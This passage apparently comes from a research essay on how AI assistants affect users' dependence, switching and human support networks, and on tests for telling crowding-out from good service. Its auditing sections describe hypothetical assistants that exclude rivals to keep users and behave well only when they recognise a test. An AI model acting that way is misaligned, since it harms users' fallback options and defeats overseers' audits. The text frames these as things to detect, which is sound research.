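A long outage would test fallback power more directly, because users would have to manage immediately with whatever they still have. It would test willingness to switch less well, because most people expect the service to return. Useful data would show whether users opened a rival assistant, asked someone they knew, or waited. Individual accounts show only how strong the reaction can be. One Reddit user described having a panic attack when a companion site was down, and another built a replacement with AI coding tools because they found waiting intolerable.

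The number of alternatives also changes over time. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study how losing access affected software developers. It argues that they couldn't have switched to other general-purpose models in significant numbers. Claude, for instance, reached Europe only in May 2024. Developers who lost access to one assistant today would have far more to choose from, so the 2023 ban is weak evidence of how many would switch now.

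### Taking the memory along

Some companies now try to make switching easier, at least for people coming to them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* describes tools that Google introduced in 2026 for moving to Gemini from assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. They work in two ways:

- **Memories.** Gemini supplies a prompt for the user to give the old assistant, asking it to write out what it knows about them. The user then gives the answer to Gemini, which builds a profile from it.
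- **Chat histories.** The user downloads an archive of old conversations and uploads it to Gemini, which makes it searchable.

The first method could spare the designer much of the explaining that put off the wildlife photographer. It can also include what the old assistant has inferred about the designer's clients, which the EU right to move personal data does not cover. But it works well only if the old assistant gives a full and accurate answer, and the designer may not notice what it leaves out.

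The archive is more complete but less organised. Her instructions might be spread over hundreds of conversations, some of which contradict later ones. Gemini could find an old rule but not the later conversation in which she changed it.

Neither method, as described, transfers her templates or her connections to other services, and she would still have to learn which jobs Gemini does badly. Someone attached to an AI companion may find that the new model responds differently even when it has all the old conversations.

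The old provider also controls how much of their chat history users can take with them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which classifies the ways companion services change or disappear, reports that the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days. Users with that limit can copy little more than two weeks of conversation by hand. It is safer to make a copy before deciding to leave, because a service can shut down, as the companion service Soulmate did in another of the paper's examples.

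Google has more reason to make memories easy to import than to make them easy to export. An assistant rewarded for the designer's long-term power might offer to keep an up-to-date export for her, but only if it planned for the possibility that she would leave or that it would fail.

Researchers could measure how much these tools help by adapting the search experiment. They could pay people to use a rival assistant for two weeks, import the old assistant's memory for half of them, and then let everyone choose which assistant to use. If many more people in the group with imported memory stayed with the rival, that would show stored information had been keeping people from switching. If both groups made similar choices, the more likely reasons for returning to the old assistant would be preference, habit or connections that the tools don't transfer.

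## Whether assistants displace human helpers and networks

Import tools can copy the designer's instructions to a new assistant, but they can't restore her relationship with a friend or an accountant she stopped calling two years ago. If enough people stop calling their helpers, helpers may also become harder to find for people who never used an assistant. The best evidence for this wider effect comes from Indian villages where a company began offering small loans, not from studies of AI.

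### When a lender came to the village

People without access to a bank often borrow from neighbours and lend to them in turn. In *Changes in Social Network Structure*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) studied how such ties changed after the arrival of microfinance (small formal loans to poor households). In 2006 a lender planned to enter 75 villages in Karnataka, India. Before it did, the researchers asked villagers about 12 kinds of contact, including whom they visited, borrowed from, asked for advice and prayed with. An industry crisis then stopped the lender's expansion after 43 villages. The researchers returned in 2012 and compared how networks had changed in those 43 villages and in the other 32.

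Microfinance reduced the chance of a tie between any two households by about 11 percent. The lender chose which villages to enter, so something else about those villages could explain the difference. A second study, in the city of Hyderabad, avoids this problem because another lender randomly chose 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter first. The rest got loans about two years later, and everyone lost access in 2010. In 2012, ties were still about 22 percent rarer in the neighbourhoods where lending began earlier. Neither overall drop quite meets the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.077 and 0.062), but finding a drop in two different settings strengthens the evidence.

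Surprisingly, ties in Karnataka declined even between households that were both unlikely to borrow. The researchers used household characteristics to predict who would borrow if loans were available, so they could compare similar households with and without a lender nearby.

| Two households unlikely to borrow | No microfinance | Microfinance |
|---|---|---|
| Had a tie in 2006 and still had it in 2012 | 48.2% | 42.4% |
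| Had no tie in 2006 but had one in 2012 | 7.5% | 5.2% |

Both differences are statistically significant, but existing ties between two likely borrowers didn't break significantly more often. Ties for exchanging advice declined about as much as ties for lending money.

A rough calculation that doesn't rely on the predictions supports this. Only 18.5 percent of households in the microfinance villages took a loan. If every lost tie had involved a borrower, the number of ties involving borrowers would have had to fall by 47 percent, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible.

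#### The empty tea shop

Their explanation starts from how people keep up friendships. Villagers go to the square or the tea shop without planning to meet anyone in particular, and ties last because people keep running into each other. In their model, person $i$ puts effort $e_i$ (between 0 and 1) into socialising, and a tie between $i$ and $j$ survives each period with probability

$$e_i \, e_j$$

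Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone starts with an effort of 0.9, so a tie survives with probability 0.81. Borrowers now need their neighbours less and cut their effort to 0.6. People who never borrowed then find fewer potential lenders at the tea shop, so they gain less from going and cut their effort to 0.75. A tie between two of them now survives with probability 0.56, although they value each other as much as before.

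In Hyderabad, these losses made the spending of households unlikely to borrow more sensitive to swings in their income, while likely borrowers saw little change. Microfinance had reduced the fallback power of people who didn't use it, because they had lost some of their informal insurance.

Formal financial services don't always destroy informal ones. Banerjee and colleagues cite an experiment in Nepal in which people who received savings accounts were less likely to lose existing ties, and a study in which members of the same microcredit group grew closer.

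Assistants also supply something people used to get from each other. If the designer stops asking her friend about contracts, she is also around less when the friend needs a logo, and a third person who used to meet them both may lose touch with each of them. A reward based only on the designer's power would leave out that third person's loss, just as the gridworld assistants' reward left out the bystander's. The village evidence, though, like the evidence on today's assistants, is only an analogy for what an empowerment reward would do.

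### Students who ask each other less

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities. The students increasingly asked AI for help instead of classmates, and some felt isolated or missed solving problems with friends. When they did ask a classmate, the classmate often passed on an AI's answer or told them to ask the AI themselves.

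That last habit resembles the case of the empty tea shop. A student who would rather learn from people can still ask someone, but gets the chatbot's answer because the helper's habits have changed.

*Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) gives counts for one large programming course. Dividing them by enrolment gives the following rates.

| Term | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
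|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No data |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The course has no comparison group, so other changes could have caused the decline. Office-hours visits partly recovered in the first term when the instructors allowed students to use AI. In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of computer science instructors, one instructor suspected that some students avoided office hours because they were ashamed of using AI and afraid that someone would find out. If so, allowing AI might bring some of them back. But the course also began to allow retakes that term, which gave students another reason to visit.

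Results from other courses are mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) includes comments from professors whose students had a course assistant. One reported far fewer emails and visits about course logistics, while others noticed no change. Another used students' after-class questions to decide what explanations to add to the assistant, so those additions depended on students continuing to ask the professor questions.

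An assistant can also answer questions that nobody would have asked a person. In a course described in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (2025), students asked the virtual assistant over 25 times as many questions as students had asked human staff the year before. Questions about theory rose from 8 to 35 percent of the total.

This is compatible with assistants completely displacing human help, even though it looks like strong evidence that they supplement it. Suppose the staff used to get 100 questions and the assistant now gets 2,500. Even if the assistant has taken all 100, they would make up only 4 percent of the questions it answers. Almost all the help in its usage log would be new, even though the staff no longer received any questions. To know whether the assistant has displaced the staff, we would need to count the questions that still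 reach them.

### Stack Overflow falls, Reddit does not

Public forums make such a count possible. Several studies have found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their estimates of how much of the fall ChatGPT caused depend on what they compare Stack Overflow with. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists five published estimates alongside its own.

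| Where | Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Other websites | −25% |
| Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| 17 Reddit advice communities | The same communities a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Reddit developer communities | The same communities a year earlier | No decline |
| A test-preparation community | None | No decline |
| 26 Reddit information communities | 90 Reddit hobby communities in the same months | +5.1% |

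The last row is their own result. They compared communities where a chatbot could plausibly answer the question, such as those for legal advice or technical support, with communities for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants. The 5.1 percent rise is not statistically significant, but the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4 percent in the first six months.

Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Communities where people ask questions out of curiosity were already shrinking by about 18 percent a year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, their posts fell by 18 percent relative to the hobby communities, so this drop does not by itself show displacement.

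In their longer comparison, which runs to November 2025, posts in the information communities rose 24 percent relative to the hobby communities. Google changed how it presents Reddit's content during that period, so the rise doesn't show that people have become keener to ask each other. Some of the posts may also be machine-written. But detection software suggests that the share of such posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones, so a large hidden fall in human questions is unlikely.

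They argue that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites doesn't rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow. That is a fair criticism of the 25 percent figure. But they measured earlier trends on Reddit, and those trends can't show whether Stack Overflow was already declining as fast.

The kinds of questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow strengthen the case that AI contributed to the decline. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that posts fell most for the most widely used programming languages, where language models had the most examples to learn from. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 percent three years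 later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing material, and the researchers found no similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022.

These are shares, so they don't show that programmers ask each other more advanced questions than before. If the total number of questions has fallen by more than about 72 percent, the number of advanced questions has also fallen.

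People who keep asking questions on a shrinking site can face longer waits for answers. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site where developers discuss software for the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. The tea-shop model predicts this, since helpers have less reason to visit when there are few questions. However, the site's most experienced members had been giving a shrinking share of the accepted answers since 2020, before assistants could have driven them away. Interest in Ethereum may also have changed, and the study has no outside measure of it.

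It isn't clear why Reddit has held up. Perhaps people who ask about a lease or a rash want to hear from someone who has been through it, while a programmer can run the suggested code to see whether it works. If so, the designer would stop asking her accountant questions with checkable answers before she stopped asking for advice about whether to take on a difficult client.

### Colleagues at work

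There is less evidence about offices, where most questions leave no public record. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intention to ask colleagues for help. It cites earlier research on the reasons. Workers who asked an AI felt more independent and less indebted than those who asked a colleague, so they went on to ask the AI more. Service employees in China who worked more with AI asked for less help because they felt they already had what they needed.

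The person asking benefits from not feeling indebted. But small debts probably help keep a working relationship going, as they did among the villagers. If the designer owes her friend a favour, the friend has a reason to call her.

What people do is stronger evidence than what they intend to do, and *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) has records of behaviour from workers who received the AI assistant Copilot. The clearest sign of time saved was that they finished documents edited with at least one coworker about 25 percent sooner, though the estimates are imprecise. One explanation the study offers is that workers used Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits. This could mean that it helped people work together or that it replaced conversations in which colleagues would have explained their changes, and completion times can't distinguish between the two.

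### Trials that add a chatbot and a trial that takes one away

Randomised trials can show whether AI changes people's social lives or only attracts people whose social lives were already different. The trials varied different things, so their seemingly conflicting results may not contradict each other.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 participants to talk to the AI companion Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but the scale counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so this result is not evidence of harm.

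*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that everybody used the chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

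Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness and sociability. This is the most quoted result, but participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than those who could talk about whatever they liked. Loneliness and dependence can therefore move in opposite directions, so a developer who measured only one could miss a problem with the other.

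In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly more than the shorter one, by about 0.10 standard deviations. Participants on the longer break also interacted with more people each day, and the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks. They spent more time socialising too, but the average difference over the whole period could be due to chance. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the other group, and they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives.

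Most participants didn't use AI for company. About 84 percent used it most often for productivity, and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. In written answers about how their social lives had changed, 8 percent of those on the longer break said they had turned to people for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 42 percent described little or no change.

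The results call for caution because participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. Also, about 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, although correcting for this difference gave similar results.

The obvious explanation for the trials' different results is that a new ten-minute task has little to displace. Someone who has used an assistant for years may have moved hundreds of small questions to it, and when they lose access, they take some of those questions back to people. The loneliness results fit this explanation, since the break helped people more the longer they had had a ChatGPT account, while how much time they spent with AI each day made no difference.

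The trial is fairly encouraging about fallback power. When their assistants disappeared, some people quickly found somebody else to ask, so they still had human help available that they hadn't been using. But each participant gave up AI alone, while the people around them carried on as before. A trial of this kind can't detect damage to the network as a whole, because both groups live in the same society and rely on the same reduced supply of helpers. Banerjee and colleagues could detect it because they compared whole villages and neighbourhoods.

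*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that among people who use AI for companionship, heavier social use was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being. The study followed people over time but didn't assign anyone to use a companion. It also measured companion use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people could have turned to the companion because they had lost touch with friends. People who use AI for companionship may also find it hardest to switch to another AI, because they can become attached to the one they use.

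### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

Trials with a few hundred people could miss rare cases of extreme dependence. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation for "reliance and dependency" on a four-step scale:

- **None:** the AI is one resource among many, and the person manages normally without it.
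- **Mild:** the person checks with it habitually or feels some discomfort without it.
- **Moderate:** the person has difficulty functioning without it and takes many problems to it.
- **Severe:** the person can't function without it, and their other support has collapsed.

Severe cases were rare, making up more than 1 in 10,000 conversations but fewer than about 1 in 300. The upper figure is the rate for severe vulnerability, the most common risk factor tracked. For a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, even the lower figure would mean 10,000 severe cases a day. These rates are per conversation, so someone who consults Claude all day could be counted many times.

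The ratings are also approximate. The model's ratings were within one step of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but one step separates having trouble without the AI from being unable to function.

Most conversations rated moderate or severe came from people who had some human support, but with gaps. In about a quarter, the person's other support had collapsed. That figure partly reflects the scale, which treats collapsed support as a sign of a severe case. Some users avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended them, which doesn't fit a simple account of the assistant driving people away from everyone else.

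Conversation logs can't show what happened to a person's other relationships, or when, because each rating is based on a single conversation. Someone who writes that they have nobody else may also be exaggerating because they are upset.

The ratings may miss dependence more often than they overstate it. Suppose the designer asks her assistant every week to prepare invoices and never mentions that her accountant has retired and her friend has moved away. Her conversations would get the lowest rating, although she might be unable to run her business without the assistant. The study's main measures would also miss her situation, because they cover whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers explicitly don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see clearly or act on their values.

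### Easy questions and lasting ties

There is reasonably good evidence that assistants replace some requests for human help. It is strongest for simple, factual questions in fields such as programming, where people can check the answer, and much weaker for personal advice. Assistants also answer many questions that people would otherwise not have asked anyone. So most of an assistant's help may be additional, even while it replaces most of the easy questions that people used to ask each other.

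Losing those easy questions could weaken the designer's relationship with her accountant. She can find out when a tax form is due without calling, but a call also lets the accountant hear that she has hired someone, and it keeps her on the accountant's list of active clients. If only hard questions are left, she may call once every two years, by which time the accountant knows little about her business and may have no room for her. Han and colleagues found that hard questions still reach other people. That finding is therefore less reassuring for a relationship between two people than for a public forum, where a stranger can answer.

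We don't yet know whether ties between people who don't use AI have thinned, as they did between the villagers who didn't borrow. The redirected students and the longer waits on the Ethereum site are hints that they have, but none of these studies mapped a whole network before and after an assistant became available.

Zhao and colleagues suggest building assistants that support contact between people. The designer's assistant could, for example, offer to send a routine question to her accountant instead of answering it. She would wait a day for an answer she could have had in seconds, so the assistant would make the offer only if its planning accounted for days when it couldn't help her.

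## Telling crowding out from good service

If the designer's assistant answers every tax question itself and never mentions her accountant, it may be squeezing the accountant out, or it may just give better answers. Its control share rises either way. To tell these apart, somebody has to find out what she could still do without the assistant and how it has treated her alternatives. (The freelancers' figures are invented, and the studies of real people are again only an analogy for an empowerment reward.)

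### How concentrated the channels are

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for one person's control channels:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of her outcomes that channel $i$ brings about. $H$ is 1 if one channel brings about all of them, and $1/n$ if $n$ channels bring about equal shares.

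| | Assistant | Her own tools | Accountant | Friend | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 |
| A year later | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.73 |

The rise from 0.30 to 0.73 is like going from 3.3 equal channels to 1.4.

The calculation requires a record of everything she gets done, including jobs that don't involve the assistant. A two-week diary would be enough. The assistant's own log covers only the jobs it worked on, so using that log would put its share at 100 percent.

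The answer also depends on how one groups the jobs. In Zou's survey, people's choices of main assistant give an $H$ of 0.41. For coding alone, where ChatGPT has 39 percent, Claude 33 and Gemini 15, it is only about 0.29. These are market shares, but one person's figures can shift in the same way. If the assistant operates a separate invoicing program for the designer, someone has to decide which of the two to count as doing the job. Counting every job once also gives a tax return the same weight as an email.

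*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) mentions another complaint about concentration measures in competition policy, that they don't show how closely products compete. For the designer, the worst problem is that an idle channel has a share of zero, so an accountant who would take her call tomorrow counts the same as one who has retired. A high $H$ is only a reason to look further.

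### Switching the assistant off

A withdrawal test measures fallback power directly. The designer switches the assistant off for a day or two, uses anything else she likes, and records which jobs she can still do on time and to a decent standard.

Suppose the channel shares of two other freelancers, Ana and Ben, both moved from 40/30/20/10 to 85/5/5/5. With the assistant on, each could choose among 16 outcomes at the start and 32 a year later.

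| | Outcomes with the assistant | Outcomes without it | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16, then 32 | 8, then 8 | 1 bit, then 2 bits |
| Ben | 16, then 32 | 8, then 2 | 1 bit, then 4 bits |

Any measurement taken with the assistant on gives the same result for Ana and Ben. The gap grew by 1 bit for both because the assistant improved, but Ben's grew by another 2 bits because he can do less alone. If similar freelancers without an assistant can still manage 8 outcomes, the assistant has made Ben, but not Ana, dependent on it.

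A single test of Ben would show only that he can manage 2 outcomes, and he may never have been able to manage more. The evidence in *Beyond Code* has the same weakness. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the productivity of the developers newest to the coding site GitHub fell by 15.2 percent, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. The newcomers may have lost skills by relying on ChatGPT, or they may not have learned them yet.

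A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing people who lose an assistant with people who never had one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant that had been given the solutions, and they lost it without warning after the first 12 problems. This group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the others, and skipped more of them.

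That difference was probably inflated. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In a second trial, the researchers screened people before introducing the AI. The difference shrank to 71 percent against 77 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

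In the second trial, people who said they mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and people who asked for hints solved 76 percent. This suggests that the kind of help matters, but participants chose how to use the AI. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group, although neither group had any help. So the groups probably differed in ability, and the three easy screening problems didn't detect it.

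Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, so they measured skill, which is only one control channel. A test of fallback power would let Ben phone his accountant or open a rival assistant. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem, and some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing the AI. Repeating the test would help separate short-lived reactions from a lasting loss of ability. If Ben struggles on the first morning but copes well on the third, most of the trouble was surprise.

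Withdrawing an assistant can also show that it has left people more capable. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that they were still faster than before they had the assistant. It also studies performance in settings where rules and proctors already keep AI out, another case in which researchers don't have to withdraw it themselves.

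### Where the requests go

A withdrawal test shows how much a person can still do, and *diversion* shows which alternatives they use to do it. In competition economics, the diversion ratio from one product to another is the fraction of customers leaving the first who switch to the second. For an assistant that is unavailable, the equivalent is

$$D_k = \frac{\text{requests that go to channel } k}{\text{all requests the assistant would have handled}}$$

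The most important figure is often $D_0$, the fraction that go nowhere.

| Out of 100 requests | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does it with her or his own tools | 30 | 8 |
| Asks the accountant or a friend | 15 | 2 |
| Uses another AI assistant | 20 | 10 |
| Waits for the assistant to return | 25 | 35 |
| Gives up | 10 | 45 |

The simplest way to collect such data is to ask people. When the UK's competition authority reviews a merger of shops, it usually asks customers where they would go if the store closed. Conlon and Mortimer explain that the authority would rather know how customers respond to higher prices, but too few would leave over a price rise for the results to be reliable.

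Asking what people would do after a price rise can give a different answer from asking what they would do after a closure, because a price rise makes only the people who were already close to leaving switch, while a closure makes everyone switch. In data on car purchases, Conlon and Mortimer found that removing a model implied around 30 percent less switching to buying no car than small price rises did. The closure question is the right one for fallback power, and the price question is the right one for whether the assistant's maker could raise its price.

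People may also predict their own behaviour badly, so it is better to watch what they do. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. Some asked other people for help, although they worried about being a burden, and two found human help more useful than the AI's. Others went back to search engines. One postponed tasks until the study ended, and another gave up organising information altogether.

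One student normally had ChatGPT check her English emails to her professor, but during the study she sent them unchecked. A simple count would treat this as a success because she used her own skill instead of ChatGPT. The count therefore needs to be paired with a measure of quality, and with a follow-up a week or two later to distinguish postponed work from abandoned work.

Wu's data show why the follow-up matters. Wu matched *AIDA*, a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers, with the records of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. The number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about 67 percent of normal on the day of an eight-hour outage, was still about 66 percent two days later, and rebounded on the third day. A short outage may therefore mainly reveal how long people can wait. The blockchain also doesn't record whether the programmers turned to another assistant.

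Trading programs that were already running carried on as usual. A withdrawal test should likewise give the designer credit for any template or script made by the assistant that still works without the assistant.

Diversion to a second assistant is less reassuring if both can fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026 (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). The providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the overlap may have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden dependency. Human helpers may also not have time for everyone who needs them at once. If Ana's accountant has 33 clients whose assistants all fail in the same week, a test that switched off only Ana's assistant would overstate her fallback power.

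### What the assistant did

If Ben's accountant has gone, finding out whether the assistant had anything to do with it requires a record of what the assistant recommended, which programs it refused to connect to, which subscriptions it cancelled, and when it could have referred Ben to someone else but didn't. Neither withdrawal nor diversion can show this.

The assistant's choices should be compared with those of a neutral adviser, someone who has the same information, cares about Ben's interests and gains nothing from who does the work. A developer could sample past requests, hide what the assistant did, and ask several experienced accountants and freelancers what they would have done. The sample has to include requests that the assistant handled itself, because the log doesn't show referrals it could have made but didn't.

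Suppose the reviewers would have referred 100 of the sampled requests to someone else and let the assistant handle another 100. An assistant with poor judgement might make both kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers, wrongly keeping 20 requests and wrongly referring 18. If it wrongly keeps 45 and wrongly refers only 2, its mistakes favour itself. Even that could come from overconfidence, so the developer could also test the assistant with matched pairs, such as two invoicing programs that are equally good for Ben, except that one makes it easy to move his records to a rival assistant. If the assistant repeatedly refuses to connect to that one, the likely reason is that the program makes it easier for Ben to leave.

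The reviewers also have to agree on how far ahead to look, because they can see neglect only by taking the longer view. An adviser thinking only about today's tax question would answer it on the spot, as the assistant did, but one thinking about next year might send it to the accountant to keep the relationship going.

Outside records can replace some of this judgement. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compares the doctors, nursing homes and financial firms that AI systems recommend with official registries of quality and misconduct. The study ran 2,010 identical prompts with web search on and off to isolate the effect of search. Registry records are independent of an AI model's biases, but they can't show whether an accountant suits Ben.

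Auditors can easily mistake other faults for exclusion. *TourMart* (2026) measures how far a travel assistant steers customers towards options that pay higher commission, and it checks separately for clumsy writing. One model hedged or refused in 55.9 percent of cases and another leaked internal codes in more than 80 percent of its messages, but neither fault is commercial steering.

A strong preference for one brand is also weak evidence of crowding out. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Samsung appeared among the first five phones in 91 percent of Gemini's answers, 97 percent of GPT's and all of DeepSeek's. Gemini's answers favoured Samsung even though Google, which makes Gemini, sells its own phones.

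Using another AI model as the neutral adviser would be cheap but risky. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reviews evidence that models favour their own writing, and more so when they are better at recognising it. Żatuchin found no reliable effect in a different set of texts. Until that disagreement is settled, it would be sensible to remove names, put every offer in the same format and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

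### Training the same assistant twice

Conduct reviews show what an assistant did, and a training comparison can help explain why. The developer trains two copies the same way, except that one copy's model of the world includes a risk that the copy will be absent, as in Heitzig and Potham's hedge. The developer then compares what simulated users can do with each copy switched on and switched off.

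In the earlier example of absorbed tools, a copy that expected enough absences would give up 0.09 bits of the designer's power with the assistant on to preserve the designer's fallback power. If the two copies are equally useful when on, the loss of fallback power was unnecessary.

To help separate neglect from action, researchers can train a third copy without the risk of absence, but make it unable to cancel subscriptions, refuse connections or discourage the user from calling a helper. If the user's alternatives decay as much as they do with the ordinary copy, the cause is neglect, but if they survive, the ordinary copy's actions were responsible.

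To tell whether the accountant was excluded deliberately or as a side effect, the developer can then offer the ordinary copy the same gain with the accountant still in place.

In Yang and colleagues' gridworld experiments with assistants that could only push boxes, the bystander lost power in 43 percent of layouts with an empowerment reward and 49 percent with goal inference, a difference that could easily be chance. When assistants could move any box from a distance, the rates were 31 and 58 percent. A comparison that uses a weak assistant could therefore miss a difference that appears with a strong one. Results in one layout also varied a lot between training runs, so a comparison needs several trained copies of each version.

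Only the developer can run these comparisons, and their accuracy depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people. If the simulated Ben never forgets how to do his accounts, both copies will look safer than they are.

### Reaching a verdict

The measurements work best in order, from cheap to expensive.

1. **Look at the shares for each kind of job.** If the assistant's share has hardly changed, it is unlikely to have crowded anything out.
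2. **Run withdrawal tests, and compare the results with similar people who have no assistant.** If fallback power has held up, the assistant is winning work through superior service, even at a share of 85 percent.
3. **If fallback power has fallen further than in the comparison group, use diversion to find the missing alternatives.** Falling diversion to the accountant, for example, shows where to look.
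4. **Review how the assistant treated those alternatives.** If it did nothing against them but also gave no warning and made no referrals, the verdict is neglect.
5. **If it did act against them, offer it the same gain with the alternatives in place.** If it accepts, the loss was a side effect. If it refuses, the verdict is active exclusion.

Ana's case ends at the second step. Ben's might end at the fourth, if his accountant closed his file after a year without contact. It would reach the fifth if the assistant had told him he no longer needed an accountant. Ben's assistant also provides excellent service while it is on, so a verdict of neglect or exclusion doesn't mean he was foolish to use it.

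The second step can't detect small losses in one person. Liu and colleagues needed 585 people to establish a difference of 6 percentage points. A fall from 8 outcomes to 2 should be obvious in Ben's own results, but a developer looking for gradual decline would have to pool many users' results.

The fix also depends on the verdict. Modelling the risk that the assistant will be absent may be enough to cure neglect. If the reward includes control share, removing the accountant could still increase the reward, and the developer would have to take control share out of it.

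### What the tests cost

Withdrawal tests make people's work harder. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues reported frustration and anxiety, and one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule to compensate. Another said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Voluntary tests are therefore likely to miss the people who depend on AI most, at the times they most need it.

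Short tests on low-stakes jobs would reduce the burden. Testing for half a day each quarter would take about 0.9 percent of a working year. The developer could test a random sample of consenting users, let them stop at any time, and leave out anyone using the assistant for something urgent.

Outages provide some tests without anyone having to arrange them. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that tracks internet services. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had a combined 51 days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6 a year earlier. Ookla counted a day when one service received more than ten times its usual number of problem reports, so user growth may explain part of the rise. Outages also tend to be short, and they don't happen at random.

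Testing also benefits people by making them practise. Several of Oh and colleagues' participants understood their work better, or felt more pride in it, when they did it themselves. But regular tests may preserve the skills they measure, in which case users tested once a year would be poor evidence about users who are never tested.

### An assistant that recognises a test

An assistant might behave well only when it recognises a test. This makes little difference during a withdrawal, because the assistant is off and the test measures how the person manages without it. But an assistant that knows the date in advance could prepare for it, for example by renewing Ben's invoicing subscription the day before and letting it lapse the day after. Random dates prevent this, because the assistant then has to keep Ben's alternatives in order all the time.

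Conduct tests are more vulnerable to an assistant that can recognize when it is being tested, especially if they use matched pairs, which may look artificial. Reviewing ordinary past requests is safer. If an assistant refers users to other people much more often in staged cases than in ordinary work, that difference is a warning sign. Training comparisons have the same weakness when the assistant can tell a simulated user from a real one.

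Regular tests may also improve an assistant's incentives if the assistant plans for them. Testing for half a day each quarter is just above the 0.5 percent pause rate that protected the designer's tools in the earlier pause-button example.

### Dependence on electricity

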